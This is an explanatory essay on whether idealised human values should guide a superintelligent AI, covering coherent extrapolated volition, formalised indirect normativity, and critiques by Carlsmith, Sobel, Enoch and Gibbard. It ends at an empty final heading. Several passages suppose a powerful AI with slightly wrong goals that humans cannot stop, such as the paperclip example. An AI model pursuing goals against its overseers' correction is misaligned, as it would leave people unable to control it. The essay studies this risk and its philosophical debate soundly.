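# Whether idealised human values should shape the universe, and why some authors distrust them

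## What reflected human values are and how they would be worked out

Reflected human values are the values people would hold if they knew more, thought more clearly and had more time to make up their minds. Philosophers have used the idea since at least the 1950s to explain what moral words mean. Researchers who think about the very long run have since applied it to a practical problem. Humanity may one day settle other star systems, or build machines powerful enough to decide on its behalf what happens there, and somebody will then have to choose how to use all that matter and energy. Present values are a poor basis for the choice because they rest partly on false beliefs, they contradict one another, and people often regret having acted on them. Some researchers therefore propose using reflected values instead, which requires deciding whose values to correct and how.

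*Idealisation* is the procedure that turns present values into *reflected values*, also called *idealised values*, for example by adding knowledge, time or consistency. *Scaling up* a set of values means using them to determine what happens to most of the reachable universe. *Lock-in* is a state in which changing some values or institutions has become impossible or very difficult. A planner can think highly of reflection and still refuse to scale up its results, because a mistake that has spread over many galaxies is hard to undo.

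### Finding the standard or setting it

Moral realists and idealising subjectivists can carry out the same idealisation and disagree about what it does. A moral realist holds that some moral claims are true whatever anyone would value on reflection. She sees reflection as a fallible way to discover those truths, so every human being might reflect with perfect care and still get the answer wrong. An idealising subjectivist holds that what you should value is whatever an idealised version of you would value, so there is no further fact for reflection to miss. On this view, you can still be mistaken today if your current values differ from those you would hold after idealisation.

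This matters most when two equally careful idealisations of one person reach different results. The realist concludes that at least one of them went wrong and looks for the error. The subjectivist may have to accept that the person has two standards, or none, so he needs a much more exact account of which procedure counts. The realist has to explain why human reflection should lead to moral truth at all.

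The philosophical precursors of these procedures differ mainly in whom they idealise. In a 1952 article, Roderick Firth analysed moral claims as claims about how any "ideal observer" would react. His observer knows every non-moral fact, can imagine every experience vividly, and is impartial. Richard Brandt idealised a more human figure, who is fully informed, imaginative, impartial and calm but otherwise normal. Both wanted one point of view that would serve for everybody.

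In the 1980s, Peter Railton argued that a person's good is what a fully informed and clear-thinking version of that person would want them to want in their actual situation. Because this good depends on each person's own idealised self, it can differ from one person to another. David Lewis's dispositional theory of 1989 defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions, which for Lewis meant the fullest imaginative acquaintance with it. He took valuing something to mean wanting to want it, so a smoker who craves a cigarette but wishes he didn't crave it does not value smoking.

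Muehlhauser and Helm recommended theories of this kind for machine ethics. They worried that a self-improving AI could become so powerful that humans could not stop it from achieving its goals. If so, people would have to get those goals right beforehand.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known plan for making a machine follow reflected values is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). In a 2004 paper of the same name, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, should begin by acting on what humanity would want under improved conditions.

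He starts by separating a decision from a volition. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, when it is actually in box B. His decision is box A, but his volition is box B, since he would choose that box if he knew where the diamond was. Giving him box A would follow his request without helping him. Fred's volition is easy to infer in this case. It is harder to infer when the question is how a powerful AI should behave, because the Fred who could answer that has had years of education, has faced moral questions that today's Fred cannot even pose, and is perhaps cleverer than any living person. The AI would have to work out what that Fred wants from a detailed model of today's Fred.

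The calculation changes each person in several ways. It adds knowledge, as with the boxes. It also adds thought, which for Yudkowsky can mean greater intelligence as well as more time. If another week on a problem would show you a simpler way to get what you want, the AI goes by what you would prefer at the end of the week. Then it makes each person more like the person he wishes he were, which begins to overrule things that people really do want. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred has decided to kill Steve. He says Steve is a danger to others, but his actual motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes one day to hate nobody. If he hated less, he would be horrified at his earlier plan. Yudkowsky concludes that the murder is no part of Fred's volition. The argument gives Fred's wishes about his desires priority over the desires themselves, as Lewis's definition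 does, and a critic can ask what justifies this priority.

The remaining steps treat humanity as a group. People don't form their values alone, so the AI also has to model how they would influence one another if they "had grown up farther together". It then looks for wishes on which the extrapolated people agree, considering how strong and clear each preference is as well as how many people hold it. A weak and confused preference of 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong and clear preference of 10 per cent. Where humanity's course depends on decisions it has not yet made, the AI leaves the options open and waits.

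How far may a machine go on the strength of such a forecast? Yudkowsky limits it with three quantities, which he admits are makeshift.

- *Spread* is unpredictability. If the best forecast is a 30 per cent chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, your volition on bananas has spread.
- *Muddle* is self-contradiction. You would refuse the banana if you got it and complain if you didn't.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to your present self. At short distance you would readily agree. At medium distance you would need long education and argument, after which the answer would look obvious. At long distance you would find it incomprehensible. Fred's change of heart about Steve is a medium-distance result.

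All of these weaken a positive instruction faster than they weaken a prohibition. Suppose there is an 80 per cent probability that our unimaginably distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons no living person can understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would justify stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecake that exists, but not filling people's lives with it. Likewise, steering humanity into one narrow kind of future takes far more agreement than ruling one out. If spread and muddle get too high, the AI leaves the problem pending, calls a programmer or shuts down rather than guessing.

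To predict one person well enough, the AI might have to simulate her in such detail that the simulation is itself a person, which would limit how it may be treated. Ruling out such simulations would also make predictions about individuals less precise. Yudkowsky hopes that populations are easier to predict. The AI might be 99 per cent confident that between 78 and 82 per cent of people would agree to some proposition, without being able to identify them.

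Yudkowsky describes CEV as an "initial dynamic", a starting procedure whose first task is to find out what procedure humanity would want in its place, not to produce a finished plan for the universe. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he describes this as superposing humanity's possible reflective equilibria, meaning the states in which people's principles and their judgements about cases fit together, and producing new code from the result. Two days after first writing down the safeguards described above, Yudkowsky decided that the rules about coherence and influence might not belong in the starting procedure, because humanity might never get rid of the programmers' first draft if every change needed broad compromise. He kept them in the text as rules that might suit a good society, but would admit them to the starting procedure only if they did not obstruct its replacement. The preference for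 "don't" over "do" is therefore not a fixed protection in CEV.

One outside check remains, the "last judge". Before the AI goes ahead, a person chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness looks at the predicted outcome and answers only yes or no. This is hard because a good future will contain things that shock us. Yudkowsky asks how Americans of 1800 would have received a view of America in 2000. Some would have been glad to see slavery gone, but even most abolitionists would have recoiled from marriage between black and white people. A judge from 1800 who vetoed whatever appalled him would have rejected that future. But a judge who tolerated everything would be no safeguard, so he has to tell a moral improvement he doesn't yet understand from a real failure. Yudkowsky doubts that he would get ten out of ten such cases right himself. He leaves it to later theory to settle whether the check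 is necessary.

The programmers may shut the system down but not choose its outcome, because if they could reject results until they got one they liked, the outcome would reflect their own values. Yudkowsky would allow them about three attempts, which he puts at 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of three).

One does not strictly have to be a subjectivist to accept CEV. Yudkowsky argues that if a moral argument is so compelling that every open-minded human who hears it must agree, the extrapolated humans will hear it and agree. This covers the moral truths that human minds would come to accept, but not any others that a realist might suspect exist. Yudkowsky also denies that CEV has any moral authority, and says he would be under no obligation to change his opinions to match its output.

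The proposal's status has changed since 2004. In *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a page last updated in August 2023, Yudkowsky presents it as the ideal thing to do with a superintelligence if one is extremely confident of being able to align it with complicated goals, but as a bad target for anyone's first attempt. He says the first such AI should carry out some limited task, and its builders could agree in advance to try CEV next.

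### A simulated thinker, or living ones

CEV is one form of indirect normativity, a term coined by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines it as the attempt to specify an AI's values by reference to something like what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions, instead of writing the values down. Christiano (2012) tried to make one version precise in *A formalization of indirect normativity*.

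His construction is much simpler than Yudkowsky's. It starts with a mathematical model of a single human brain and defines an environment in which that person has a powerful computer and a very long time to think. The person's deliberation produces a utility function, which is a rule that scores possible outcomes, and the real AI acts to get a high score. The AI only has to reason about what the simulation would produce, not run it, just as a mathematician can know things about a number without writing out its digits.

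CEV prescribes the improvements (knowledge, speed, growth in company), whereas Christiano prescribes a person and a room and lets the person decide how to improve. Nobody then has to settle in advance what a contestable phrase like "more the person you wish you were" means. But the result depends far more on who is chosen, and on whether a human mind stays sane and recognisable through such a long period of thought. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a post on a personal blog, adds that the scheme assumes consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter morally, from the first step. This seems right, because a thinker who came to believe that some acts are wrong whatever they lead to would have to express that conclusion as a score for outcomes. Christiano didn't consider the scheme an adequate solution to controlling AI, but he did think it was the first precise goal he knew of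 that would not obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

The other alternative is for living people, rather than hypothetical minds, to do the reflecting over generations before they commit the universe's resources to anything. EA Forum's *Long reflection* collects proposals for such a period, ranging from centuries to a million years. This approach doesn't depend on anyone's definition of extrapolation, and the people involved can notice if the process goes bad and say so. But real history contains accidents that an idealisation could leave out. Yudkowsky gives this as his reason for not asking an AI what civilisation will think in a thousand years. By then everyone might have accidentally blissed themselves out while tinkering with their own brains, and an accurate forecast would give the opinions they held in that state.

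Extrapolating people's values can be combined with letting them decide for themselves. In 2004, Yudkowsky hoped that coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would give emergency first aid and a breathing space, after which people would grow up and make their own decisions. He expected direct voting to replace extrapolation once people's decisions no longer strayed far from their volitions.

### The choices no procedure can avoid

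Every version has to settle what it takes as input. This matters because a procedure that starts from people's choices will correct different things from one that starts from their emotions or their stated principles. Sotala, in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, argues that no satisfactory definition of human values exists and that the standard concept of preference is inadequate. He suggests treating values as mental representations that encode what the brain's reward learning has marked as good.

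The values to be extrapolated could be the builders', those of an especially wise group, or everyone's. Starting with a wise group would leave less to correct, but somebody would have to pick its members. Yudkowsky calls that taking over the world by proxy, and adds that if the best people aren't good enough, their values need extrapolating too, in which case one might as well extrapolate everyone's. His main argument for including everyone is a thought experiment in which al-Qaeda programmers are about to build a superintelligence and sincerely fear getting it wrong. They would reject your advice to adopt liberal values, but they might accept advice to distrust their present opinions, extrapolate, and include all of humanity. They would give you the same advice, since they know you would never agree to include only Muslims. People can therefore recommend this policy to their enemies, and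 it removes a reason to fight over who builds the machine. The argument is strongest while nobody knows what the extrapolation would produce, and it offers little guidance about beings who cannot take part in such a bargain, especially animals.

Using more knowledge to idealise someone's values removes more mistakes, but it also makes the result harder for them to recognise as their own. *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* argues for limiting this change by aiming for a result that is merely adequate. The result must not be disastrous by the person's current values, and any strong value must keep a strong influence unless the person's other values strongly oppose it. These conditions protect against losing something precious through a clever argument, but they protect a deep prejudice just as well.

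People could reflect on their values alone or together. Reflecting alone would shield them from fashion and gifted persuaders, but reflecting together is closer to how people really come to their values, and Yudkowsky counts on social forces that make people kinder. The result could also be either one verdict for humanity or each person's wishes carried out separately. Individual treatment looks safer for minorities. Yudkowsky, who used to be a strict libertarian on this point, prefers to start collectively because that choice is reversible. An extrapolated humanity could decide to give everyone a private domain, but people who started in separate domains could not rewrite the rules dividing them, so the programmers would have to get those permanent rules right at the first attempt. He also argues that a six-month-old's own volition may not include growing into a human adult, and that a strictly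 individual rule would give the parents no say.

There are several ways to combine the results. Giving each person one vote ignores how much people care. Weighting views by strength lets a small group that strongly opposes something block it when the majority hardly minds, which helps minorities and also anyone with very strong feelings. Representatives could instead bargain, but bargaining needs a baseline, the outcome that follows if they reach no deal, and a badly chosen baseline can be disastrous. Bostrom had suggested one in which each party has some chance of becoming dictator. Thomas Cederborg pointed out a flaw in this, which Yudkowsky accepted in 2023. Suppose that 1 per cent of people truly want to create a hell for everyone else, that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, and that heaven is worth 1. If the other 99 per cent agree on heaven, the baseline is worth 0.99 × 1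 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to them. That is worse than nothing, so they would do better to give up the entire future in return for a promise of no hell. Yudkowsky commented that anyone who can't reliably spot this flaw, possibly including himself, isn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

### Why defenders rely on reflection anyway

Defenders of reflected values argue that choosing decent values and writing them down would be worse. Yudkowsky describes human motivation, very roughly, as a sum of some hundreds of drives, *U*₁ + *U*₂ + … + *U*₂₄₅. A programmer with a list of ten fine principles captures at best rough copies of the first ten. A powerful optimiser would give the rest no weight and sacrifice them without limit. It might protect people from every harm but leave them no liberty. Even a list that captured every drive would preserve the errors of its time. Yudkowsky suggests that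 if the ancient Greeks had built a superintelligence, they would have told it to aim for glorious deaths in battle. This is a good argument against permanently fixing a short list of values, but a weaker one against leaving the matter open and letting living people go on arguing.

Defenders also point to past moral progress. People alive today remember when black Americans had to ride at the back of the bus, and Yudkowsky expects that some ordinary practice of today will look as bad to our descendants. If moral opinion has improved through learning and argument, more of both should improve it further. But the people who judge these changes to be improvements are themselves products of the changes. Yudkowsky's later page answers that changes count as progress when they follow from new facts, from considering more arguments, or from better self-knowledge. This test is sensible, but few historical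 changes clearly pass it. The United States, for example, ended slavery through a civil war, and nobody can say how much argument alone would have achieved.

Two scientists who disagree wildly about the mass of the electron can still agree on how to find out, and neither would be happy with a machine that had the other's figure, or a compromise between the two, built in. People with opposed moral views might likewise endorse a common procedure for settling their disagreement, as long as each expects to be proved right, or at least doesn't know that he won't be.

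The last argument answers critics who object that most people are rotten and that their reflected values would be rotten too. To judge them rotten, a critic must have something better in mind, and a human brain came up with it. Yudkowsky holds that extrapolation works through exactly that capacity, the ability to look at an imagined future and say "Yuck". The argument succeeds in showing that the critic can't do without reflection, but it doesn't follow that he should trust everybody else's. Yudkowsky himself calls it a real possibility under CEV that only 20 per cent of humanity would turn out kind on extrapolation, and that the other 80 per cent would vote to let anyone with enough computing power create innocent minds and torture them. Writing in a rule against this would mean that the programmers were deciding for humanity after all, so he leaves it to the last judge to say no.

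## Checking whether idealisation gives a single answer

A last judge can veto the outcome of an extrapolation only if there is one. CEV and similar proposals assume that careful reflection would lead a person, or a species, to one set of values or to several similar sets. If equally careful reflections could lead the same person to very different values, the phrase "what she would value on reflection" doesn't refer to any particular set. Whoever runs the procedure then chooses among the results for her, perhaps without noticing.

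### Three ways to repair one inconsistency

Suppose a woman has to rank three ways of settling a distant planet, where the numbers measure how well people's lives go:

- X has two billion people at 75.
- Y has one billion people at 100 and another billion at 40.
- Z has one billion people at 100 and nobody else.

She prefers X to Y because X is more equal and has the higher total. She prefers Y to Z because the first billion people lose nothing and a billion more get lives worth living. But she also prefers Z to X, because she would rather have fewer people who all flourish than twice as many who all have noticeably less. Each judgement is respectable by itself. (The example adapts the mere addition paradox, a puzzle by the philosopher Derek Parfit.)

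Together, her judgements form a circle. If she would pay a small fee for every swap she prefers, a trader could get her to swap Z for Y, Y for X, and X for Z, leaving her with what she started with after paying three fees. An idealisation that makes her consistent has to break the circle, and dropping any one of the judgements is enough.

| Judgement dropped | Judgements kept | Resulting order, best first |
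|---|---|---|
| Z over X | X over Y, Y over Z | X, Y, Z |
| X over Y | Y over Z, Z over X | Y, Z, X |
| Y over Z | Z over X, X over Y | Z, X, Y |

Every repair keeps two of her judgements and reverses the third. Across the three repairs, each option comes first once, second once and last once, so consistency alone gives her no reason to prefer any of them. She could drop the judgement she holds most weakly, or the one she has thought about least, but these may be different judgements, and choosing between the two rules takes a further value judgement. She could also consistently call all three options equally good, but then she would give up all three judgements. More information about the planets won't obviously help, since her inconsistency doesn't come from ignorance about them. If she settles the pairs one at a time and sticks to what she has settled, the winner depends on which pair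 she leaves until last.

A majority vote among three reflected versions of her, one for each row of the table, fails too. Two of them prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X, which reproduces the original circle.

### Choosing the procedure

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith generalises this difficulty in his 2021 essay *On the limits of idealized values*. He criticises idealising subjectivism, the view that reflection sets the standard of value instead of discovering it. This had been something like his own best guess about the nature of value.

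Carlsmith suspects that the view gets its appeal from easy cases. In one, Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but the puppy is an unconscious robot. If he knew this he would stop caring, so he is only wrong about how to get what he wants. Giovanni's case is harder. He thinks that you may not let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that you may buy the suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and that there is no morally relevant difference between the two cases. He has to give up one of these beliefs, and he can't work out which from facts about suits or children. In another case, Harriet wants a colleague to suffer and wishes that she didn't.

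Most of the work of idealisation resembles Giovanni's case or Harriet's. Idealisation would be trivial for Clippy, an imaginary robot with "maximise paperclips" written in a particular slot in its code. Engineers could expand Clippy's knowledge and then check that the slot still held the same words. Humans have no such slot. Their beliefs, habits and wants are tangled together, and the procedure has to derive values from them. So we can't require the procedure to leave a person's values unchanged, because on this view her values are whatever it produces.

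Some procedures are obviously bad, such as a knock on the head, but others are harder to judge. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or faulty logic, yet regularly turns altruists into egoists. If an altruist learns that it would do the same to her, it is unclear whether her idealisation should include reading it, because she would call the effect brainwashing now and an education afterwards. Carlsmith considers treating an influence as suspect if it could have persuaded people of anything. By this test, love of one's home town would also be suspect, since people brought up elsewhere love other places. The test would also miss ideas that take people over because of their content.

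Carlsmith finds full information the most plausible candidate for a procedure that the facts alone pick out, because someone who knows everything has nothing left to learn from the world. But such a being would hardly resemble the person it came from. Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world consists of light bouncing around tiny mirror-like machines. Galaxy Joe concedes that the machines probably aren't conscious and that he can't explain their appeal to ordinary Joe, but he says that filling the world with happy puppies instead would be a ridiculously serious mistake. Ordinary Joe can't tell whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or gone badly wrong.

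Full information may also fail to single out one set of values. Two versions of a person who eventually read all the same books might end up with different values because they read them in a different order. Subjectivists usually follow Hume in thinking that facts alone can't determine what you should want for its own sake. If so, Carlsmith points out, having all the facts doesn't settle the question any more than having some of them does. Requirements such as empathy, vivid imagination or a calm mood would reduce the number of candidates, but each needs a defence, such as a reason to count what a person values when calm and not what they value when passionate.

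An obvious alternative is to idealise each person in the way she now prefers, but her preferences about procedures may conflict too. It's also unclear why those preferences should overrule her others, since Harriet's cruel wish and her wish to be rid of it are both desires. This approach also assumes she can't be wrong about the procedure, when people reasonably judge procedures by their results. If Harriet discovered that her favourite method of reflection would make her give up something she loves, she might decide the method was faulty.

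The remaining option is the procedure she would prefer after idealisation, which is circular. It resembles defining the best voting system as the one that would win under the best voting system. A weaker condition would require only that people who have been through a procedure approve of it, but competent brainwashing would meet that condition too. Stopping the regress by simply choosing a procedure looks arbitrary. It is unclear why ten copies of you thinking for a thousand years should define what is good for you, rather than a hundred copies, or a billion years.

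Carlsmith's complaint about passivity is that a subjectivist treats each choice as an attempt to match a standard set by her idealised self. If she were that idealised self, with all the information, and asked what she should do, her reasoning would go in a circle. She should do whatever she would do with all the information, but what she would do is try to do what she should. To get out of this loop she has to make a choice that sets the standard, and Carlsmith thinks she needs such choices all along the way, not only at the end. A friend of his was upset by the thought that his own idealised self might be a Voldemort. Carlsmith answers that this would be just another fact about the friend, who could still reject Voldemort's values.

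Carlsmith's conclusion keeps two modest claims. A person who already values something can be mistaken about how to get it, and she can choose how much authority to give to the opinions of various hypothetical selves. One such self he likes to consult is an imagined ghost of himself that has endless patience and can travel anywhere in space and time, but isn't much cleverer than he is. If the ghost told him not to do something, he would be inclined to listen. When he imagines such ghosts founding a civilisation and gradually growing stranger, he trusts them less and less, and he finds no fact that determines when he should stop trusting them.

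Defenders of a plan to act on reflected values can no longer describe the extrapolation as simply finding out what people want, because they have already chosen which of people's many possible successors to ask.

### Whether one mind can compare its possible lives

Philosophers had been attacking Carlsmith's favoured candidate, the kind of account Railton gave of a person's good, since at least 1988. Such accounts rely on an adviser who fully understands every life open to that person. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls this approach unworkable because he doubts that anyone could be such an adviser.

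Sobel starts from the point that knowing what a life is like may require living it. Some experiences are open only to people who have not had certain others, and his best-known example is a first kiss. An adviser who has sampled dozens of your possible first kisses can't feel the next one as someone who had never kissed anybody would. If the adviser lives your possible lives one after another and remembers them, the early ones affect how he experiences the later ones. Suppose instead that he forgets each life before he starts the next and recovers all the memories at the end. Then he remembers conflicting judgements of the same lives. For example, he thought little of the gambler's life while living as a monk, and couldn't stand the monk's while living as a gambler. Combining these judgements requires a rule, which brings back the question of which rule to use. Sobel also suggests that an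 adviser so far above us might find our lives so wretched that he wished us dead.

Connie Rosati's 1995 article *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* adds an argument about personality, which Norlin (1995) sets out in a review. Choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined obtuseness is unlike choosing between ice cream flavours, because the choice changes which sensibilities you have. Normal people can fully appreciate either life only if they are already a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would be so adaptable that he would have no personality of his own with which to prefer one. Rosati also argues that your good must connect with what you care about. If you lack empathy and your adviser needs it to understand your options, you may not care about his recommendations.

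Norlin is right that Rosati shows the adviser is very hard to imagine but does not quite show that he is impossible. He also notes that her arguments apply only to accounts that require complete information. An account that requires only what the person is capable of knowing might avoid them. But a planner who adopts such an account must say whether "capable" means capable in a week, in a thousand years or with an enlarged brain, and the answer could change the result.

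crazy88, a pseudonymous contributor to the forum LessWrong, co-wrote an article that defends CEV in a different way. It argues that Sobel's opponents use the adviser to define what is good for someone, so any error is fatal, whereas CEV only has to estimate what is good for them well enough. The article proposes extrapolating many versions of a person, from different starting times and along different paths, and letting some of them vote and trade in a kind of parliament, an idea taken from Bostrom. Estimates can tolerate noise, but there has to be something to estimate, and a subjectivist who denies that the person's reflected values exist apart from some procedure can't say what the parliament is estimating. The parliament also needs rules, and majority voting wouldn't solve the problem of the woman with her three planets.

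People who still disagree after reflection pose the same problem as one person whose reflection yields conflicting answers. In *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, Adler (2016) considers theories on which the idealised preferences of a community of advisers constitute moral facts. If the advisers can still disagree after idealisation, these theories need a way to combine their rankings. Adler says social choice theorists have hardly explored this problem.

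### Why a subjectivist should idealise at all

David Enoch's 2005 article *Why Idealize?* challenges the step before all of these, the decision to idealise at all. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to put a fresh battery in your watch, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and the battery wouldn't matter. A realist can likewise justify improving her judgement, because she thinks that what is good doesn't depend on what she judges to be good. A subjectivist thinks desires make things good, so he needs a different reason for improving the desires first.

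Subjectivists have an obvious motive to idealise. The philosopher Richard Chappell, in *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006), observes that if your disapproval is enough to make something wrong for you, you can never be mistaken and have no reason to reflect. Enoch grants that idealised desires give more believable answers than actual ones, but objects that the repair is ad hoc. In his view, subjectivists adjust the theory until it gives the answers they wanted, and those answers came from somewhere other than the theory.

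Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, defends subjectivism. He argues that someone who wants a thing under a false impression of it doesn't, in an important sense, want the thing as it is. He compares idealisation to a careful ice cream tasting. To learn which flavour you like best, the testers rinse your palate between flavours and vary their order, and they don't need a view about which flavour ought to win. Idealisation similarly gives a person an accurate forecast of what each option would be like and then lets her preferences decide. Enoch wasn't persuaded, and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

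Sobel's answer seems to work, but it justifies much less than most idealisations include. It explains why a reflected person should know what her options are like. It gives no reason to make her kinder, more consistent or more like the person she wishes she were, and CEV explicitly does the last of these. Sobel also says that an idealisation loses this justification if it can't provide an accurate forecast of those options. In his argument about first kisses, he claimed that nobody can have such a forecast for all the lives open to them, and in 2009 he still listed this among the serious problems for the view.

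### Consistent cruelty

Consistency was one of the improvements that Sobel's rationale left unsupported, and a thought experiment by the philosopher Allan Gibbard shows that consistency alone can leave a cruel aim intact. His "ideally coherent Caligula" wants above all to make other people suffer. He knows all the relevant facts and pictures his victims' pain vividly, which is part of what he enjoys. He feels no pity and has no wish to be a better man, so neither conflicts with his aim. Fred, in Yudkowsky's example, would drop his plan to kill Steve because he already believes that hatred never justifies killing, but Caligula has no such belief, so more thought would make him better at torture without changing his aim.

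Cruel values can be as consistent with each other as kind ones, and becoming consistent can even make someone worse. A tyrant who enjoys cruelty but occasionally feels pity could become consistent by getting rid of the pity.

Gibbard was replying to Christine Korsgaard, who argues in the tradition of Kant that anyone who values his own humanity must, to be consistent, value everybody else's. If she is right, Caligula has made a mistake in reasoning. Her argument depends on that inference, and her critics deny that valuing your own humanity commits you to anything about other people's.

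Sharon Street instead accepts the consequence in her 2009 article *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, granting that a perfectly coherent Caligula would have reason to torture people. She argues that this sounds absurd because we picture an ordinary human tyrant, who surely has some conflicting attachments, when the example requires a mind quite alien to ours. Her title refers to another of Parfit's inventions, a man who cares about his pleasures and pains except those that fall on future Tuesdays. In *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Chappell discusses Street's remark that if this man starts to mind the pain once Tuesday arrives, his earlier and later selves are in conflict. Requiring consistency over time might therefore exclude him, but it wouldn't exclude Caligula, who wants the same thing every day.

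The example proves only that such a mind is possible. Whether real people's bad values could survive reflection is an empirical question, and a more worrying one. But a planner who counts on consistency to filter out cruelty is relying on people having enough kindness at the start, and on the procedure resolving their conflicts in favour of that kindness. A subjectivist can still oppose Caligula, and can even use "ought" in a sense that makes "Caligula ought to stop" true, but can't say that Caligula is wrong about what is valuable relative to Caligula.

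### What each reply costs

The most cautious reply is to act only where reasonable idealisation procedures agree. Carlsmith thinks they would agree about a good deal. He doubts that many of his possible reflected selves would devote themselves to eating bricks, and he thinks practically all of them would call it a mistake if he spent his life torturing cats. This approach works well for prohibitions, since we can rule out a planet of torture if all three reflected versions of the woman rank it last.

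But her three orders don't all agree about any pair among X, Y and Z. A rule of unanimity then doesn't settle what to do with the planet, and leaving it empty is also a decision. Someone also has to decide which procedures count as reasonable. If the list is broad, it might include a procedure that produces a Caligula, and then the procedures would agree on hardly anything. Narrowing the list can produce agreement by excluding the procedures that would have disagreed.

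Another approach treats the conflicting results like competing hypotheses, giving each a probability and choosing the option with the best average score. If the woman gives 2 points to the best option in each order, 1 to the middle and 0 to the worst, and thinks the orders equally likely, all three options average exactly 1. If she raises the probability of the first order to 40 per cent and lowers the others to 30 per cent each, X wins with 1.1, ahead of Y at 1.0 and Z at 0.9. The method is sensitive to small changes, but it handles compromises well. A fourth option that scored 1.5 in every order would beat the other three.

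A realist can say that those probabilities measure how likely each order is to be correct. If no order is correct, they express how much the woman wants each of her possible successors to count, which is a value judgement presented as a forecast. The scores raise the same problem, because the method assumes that a point in one order is worth as much as a point in another.

A related argument treats deference to reflection as a safe bet. If the procedures converge, you gain by following them, and if they don't, all outcomes have equal standing and you lose nothing. One reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that this is true only for people whose values are still vague. Someone with firm convictions could lose what she cares about most to a procedure with no special claim on her. That seems right, but firmness alone is a poor guide to who should be excused from reflecting, since fanatics also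 have firm convictions.

Moral realism removes much of the difficulty. If it is true, at least two of the woman's three orders contain a mistake, Caligula is wrong about what is valuable, and idealisation makes sense for the same reason as the fresh battery. But we still wouldn't know which orders contain the mistakes. If careful reflection produced the three orders equally often, it would be right at most a third of the time, so a realist ought to find divergence more alarming than a subjectivist does. A realist must also explain why human moral opinion should track truths that exist independently of it. Carlsmith, discussing his essay with readers, said that realists have basically no answer. One reader replied that an answer may exist which humans are not yet clever enough to find. That is possible, but planners can't use such an answer until someone finds it.

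Carlsmith's own reply is that people have to choose part of what they value. This fits the example best, because even when the woman knows all the facts, she still has to decide which of her judgements to give up. He admits that he has no worked-out account of how such a choice differs from picking at random, except that the chooser isn't indifferent. If her choice creates the standard, she can't choose wrongly, which is a strange thing to say about deciding what to do with a planet.

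The problem is worse when a group has to choose. One person can take responsibility for her own ideals, but several billion people need a procedure for choosing together, and they may disagree about that as well. Yudkowsky could recommend CEV even to his enemies because they wouldn't have to accept his values. A plan loses some of this advantage if it openly includes somebody's choices, and it would be wrong to keep the advantage by concealing them.

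In a podcast interview with Rob Wiblin, *#152* (Wiblin, Rodriguez and Harris, 2023), Carlsmith recommends helping a wiser civilisation come about and leaving it the questions we can't answer, rather than having people alive today do the choosing. He also says we should give up hoping for a theory that guarantees we are acting safely. The wiser civilisation would know more than we do and make fewer factual mistakes, but on his account of value it would still have to choose.

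## Judging the values people would bring to reflection

Gibbard's hypothetical coherent Caligula shows that cruel values could survive reflection. A planner also needs to know how many real people hold values that would do great harm at cosmic scale, and how many of them would keep those values after learning more and thinking for longer. Researchers have some rough evidence about what people want now, but almost none about what they would want after reflection.

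### Why another human should be safer than an AI

Yudkowsky has long argued that a powerful AI with slightly wrong goals would leave the universe almost worthless. The usual example is an AI that turns everything within reach into paperclips. In his January 2024 essay *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith asks why this argument should apply only to machines. People also differ in what they value, so if a small difference can ruin the future when an AI has total power, it should also be able to ruin it when another person has that power.

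Some of Carlsmith's examples come from Yudkowsky's own writing. Yudkowsky thinks the future would lose its worth if people lost the ability to get bored and repeated one perfect experience forever, or if they lived in machines that fed them pleasant illusions. Carlsmith has friends whose ethics would allow such futures. If these friends kept that view after reflection, Yudkowsky would have to see them much as he sees the paperclip maker.

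Carlsmith calls it "a strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis" that reflection would bring people's values together because humans have similar bodies, brains and upbringings. He compares classical utilitarians, who want the greatest surplus of happiness over suffering, with negative utilitarians, who want only to reduce suffering. They think in similar ways and read the same blogs, but with unlimited power a classical utilitarian would fill the universe with bliss and a negative utilitarian would empty it. Many people also want good things mainly for themselves and their families, and two thorough egoists could agree about every fact but still disagree about which of them should be rich.

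The reasons for expecting an AI's values to drift also apply to people. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, expects the first powerful AIs to have a tangle of motives rather than one clear goal, so small details would determine how they resolve their inner conflicts. This is also a fair description of a human mind. Yudkowsky adds that failed predictions correct false beliefs, but nothing similar corrects a goal. Carlsmith asks which part of this doesn't apply to humans.

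Someone who followed this reasoning to its end would trust nobody else with the future, nor even themselves a week from now, since a book or a love affair might slightly change their values. Carlsmith doesn't go that far. He thinks a great many humans would create a far better future than one full of paperclips, and he is wary of judging people by what they would do as dictators of the universe. Others object that it is foolish to argue about which humans should be in charge while AI threatens all of them. That may be a good reason to deal with AI first, but it doesn't make people's values compatible. Anyone who wants to scale up human values has to give evidence that reflection brings them together, or explain why small differences matter less than Yudkowsky thinks. If small differences do matter less, an AI with slightly wrong goals is also less frightening.

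### Values that resist correction

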